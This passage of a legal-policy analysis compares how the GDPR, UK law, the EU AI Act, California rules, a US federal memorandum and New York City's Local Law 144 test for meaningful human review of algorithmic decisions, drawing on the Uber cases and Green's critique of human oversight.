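When one organisation both runs the software and makes the decision, an older test is more useful. Guidance issued in 2018 by the Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data protection authorities, required human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, summarises the main condition: the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidance, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data.

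Two Dutch courts applied this idea to the same procedure and reached opposite conclusions. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software flagged suspicious activity, a specialised team investigated under internal protocols, and two employees had to agree before deactivating an account. The lower court accepted Uber's explanation and found meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

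In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the judges found that Uber had not shown that the work of its team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers. Uber also gave no example or figure for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. The procedure on paper had not changed, but this time the judges wanted evidence that it made a difference.

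The court held that the drivers had a right to the information they wanted about the software only if the decision was solely automated. They succeeded because the human review was symbolic. If Uber had shown that a person seriously considered each case, the drivers could not have used this right to find out how the software had influenced that person. Metikoš thinks this is too narrow, since an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person makes. He prefers a 2020 ruling in which Austria's data protection authority granted such a request although the decision in question was not fully automated.

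### The UK's version

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* quotes the new test of whether there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations must also consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, produced the decision.

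The ICO published draft guidance on these articles in March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its previous guidance remains available until it finalises the new version. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* reports that the ICO proposes a broad meaning for "decision", which would make it harder to argue that a system merely produces a score.

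The Act also makes automation easier to justify. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that a British organisation can now rely on its legitimate interests, provided it tells people about automated decisions and gives them a way to contest those decisions, including human review. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive information such as health data. Organisations may become more honest about what their software does, because admitting to automation now brings fewer legal restrictions, but they may also automate more decisions.

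### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bases its main duties on what a system is for. An annex lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and some police work. A system can be high-risk even if a person makes every decision.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also have a limited job, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, checking past decisions for unusual patterns, or preparing for an assessment. The supplier judges whether its system qualifies and must document its reasons.

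A supplier could rarely avoid the high-risk category by describing a tool that ranks job applicants as "preparatory", because a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, and ranking applicants normally involves profiling. Summarising tools are harder to classify, since a tool that condenses an applicant's file might determine the outcome without evaluating anyone.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, to support them, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Neither article requires anyone to measure how often overseers override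 the system or how many errors they catch.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

### Three American tests

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. They apply when software replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

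An earlier draft of California's privacy rules also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision, which would have included many recommendation tools. The regulator dropped that wording, so whether the rules apply now depends largely on what the human reviewer does. California's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, still cover systems that facilitate human decisions. A hiring tool could therefore fall under the discrimination rules but outside the privacy rules.

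An OMB memorandum of April 2025 classes a US federal agency's use of AI as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so adding a reviewer does not remove the duties that come with that label. However, the agency decides what counts as a principal basis.

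New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring tools independently audited for bias, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if its output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other criterion, or is used to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer that officially gives a score and an interview equal weight would be outside the law, even if its recruiters nearly always followed the score.

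### The tests side by side

| Rule | Influence on the outcome | Reviewer's competence | Power to change the result | Evidence of review | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the SCHUFA judgment and 2018 guidance | A score can be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it | Required | Required | The organisation must show that review is more than symbolic | In force |
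| UK Articles 22A–22D | The extent of profiling is one consideration | Part of the ICO's view of meaningful involvement | Part of the ICO's view of meaningful involvement | General duty to demonstrate compliance | In force; new guidance in draft |
| EU AI Act, Articles 6(3), 14 and 26 | Exemption possible without material influence, but never with profiling | Competence and training required | Overseer must be able to disregard or reverse outputs | System logs, but no measure of the overseers | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
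| California privacy regulations | Software must replace or substantially replace a human decision | Must know how to interpret the output | Authority required | Reviewer must analyse the output and other relevant information | In force; existing users have until January 2027 |
| US federal memorandum | Output must be a principal basis for the decision | Does not affect whether a use is high-impact | Does not affect whether a use is high-impact | Not needed to classify a use | In force |
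| New York City Local Law 144 | Output must be the only or heaviest factor, or overrule others | Not considered | Not considered | None; the audit covers bias in the tool | In force |

### One recommender under each test

In the hypothetical grants agency's northern office, caseworkers override 2% of the software's recommendations and 0.5% of its proposed refusals. Under the GDPR, this would look much like the SCHUFA case, because caseworkers accept nearly every proposed refusal. Green notes that the Working Party and the ICO have both warned that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, but the warnings set no threshold.

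The southern office also has an override rate of 2%, but its blind sample showed no deference, so its caseworkers have a good claim to be making the decisions. The two offices could therefore differ in legal status even though they have the same software and override rate, and the agency would need that sample to defend the southern office. The UK test would probably distinguish them in the same way.

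California's privacy regulations cover businesses, so the comparison here is a private lender with the same figures as the northern office. Its officers would have the authority to change a refusal, and probably the competence, but the lender would have trouble showing that they analysed anything besides the recommendation. If its logs showed that they seldom opened the application, the regulator could treat the refusals as automated.

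A US federal agency with a 2% override rate would find it hard to deny that its software was a principal basis for refusing grants, even with caseworkers involved. In New York, an employer with the same rate could still claim that its hiring score counted for no more than the interview. The override rate would cast doubt on that claim, but the law does not require the employer to calculate the rate.

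Under the AI Act, software that assesses eligibility for essential public assistance is high-risk in both offices, whatever the caseworkers do. A low override rate does not breach Article 14 or Article 26. The northern office's 15% catch rate on seeded cases would be better evidence that its oversight was ineffective.

### Enforcement so far

The biggest penalty under Article 22 came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with a complaint to the French authority in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), and covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. The Dutch authority found that the software also permanently deactivated some drivers with low customer ratings. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction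 Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the case shows that reviewers' intervention must be effective and capable of changing the outcome.

Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says the suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, and appeals often reduce or overturn such penalties.

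The earlier Amsterdam case cost Uber much less. In October 2023, a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 for failing to give drivers the information they had won in April, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to the drivers' union ADCU's statement *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The foundation WIE International has since brought a claim against Uber over software that sets drivers' pay and allocates rides, arguing that no human takes part in these decisions, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*.

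The ICO has so far concentrated on guidance. Its finding that many recruitment tools make decisions in practice concerns recent behaviour, since the ICO spoke to the employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*.

Enforcement in New York has been weak. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found bias audits posted by 18 and notices to candidates by 13. It could not determine how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer that decides the law doesn't cover its tool has no reason to post anything. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

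### Can people do what the rules require?

Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty were laws or bills restricting solely automated decisions, 14 were documents under which people must keep their discretion, and seven required meaningful human input. He argues that most research shows people cannot oversee algorithms reliably, and that requiring them to do so makes flawed systems look safe enough to adopt.

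His evidence includes a finding that London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. US judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people the tool would release, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. So an override rate well above 2% would not have reassured him.

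Green also criticises *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it cannot change any sentence, and that if it can, it raises the concerns that led the court to insist on discretion.

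Oversight rules can also shift blame downwards. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible than the detective. He wants agencies to test oversight first with lay people and then with the staff who would use the algorithm.

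Green argued that, at least by the letter of the law, any nominal human involvement would be enough to escape a ban on solely automated decisions. He wrote before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam appeal ruling and the Uber fine, which weaken part of his case. The Amsterdam judges did not accept nominal involvement, and the Dutch authority backed the same principle with a very large fine. An organisation that expects a regulator to ask for evidence has a stronger reason to make its human review real, or to admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards.

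That does not answer Green's point about ability, because Uber's staff could have read every file and telephoned every driver and still confirmed wrong accusations. An organisation that admits to automation must usually offer human review on request. Green distrusts this too, because people have to know about the review and have already been harmed by the time they ask for it. The evidence on ability is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that the Allegheny hotline staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors, but the later Swedish study supports him, since only a fifth of caseworkers in it beat the algorithm.

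If regulators treat frequent agreement with recommendations as a sign of token review, an agency can protect itself by telling staff to reject more of them, including correct ones. Regulators could instead ask for the results of blind first judgements and seeded cases. These would be harder to manipulate in this way, and would provide the kind of evidence that Green wants before an agency adopts a system. None of the rules in the table requires either type of test.
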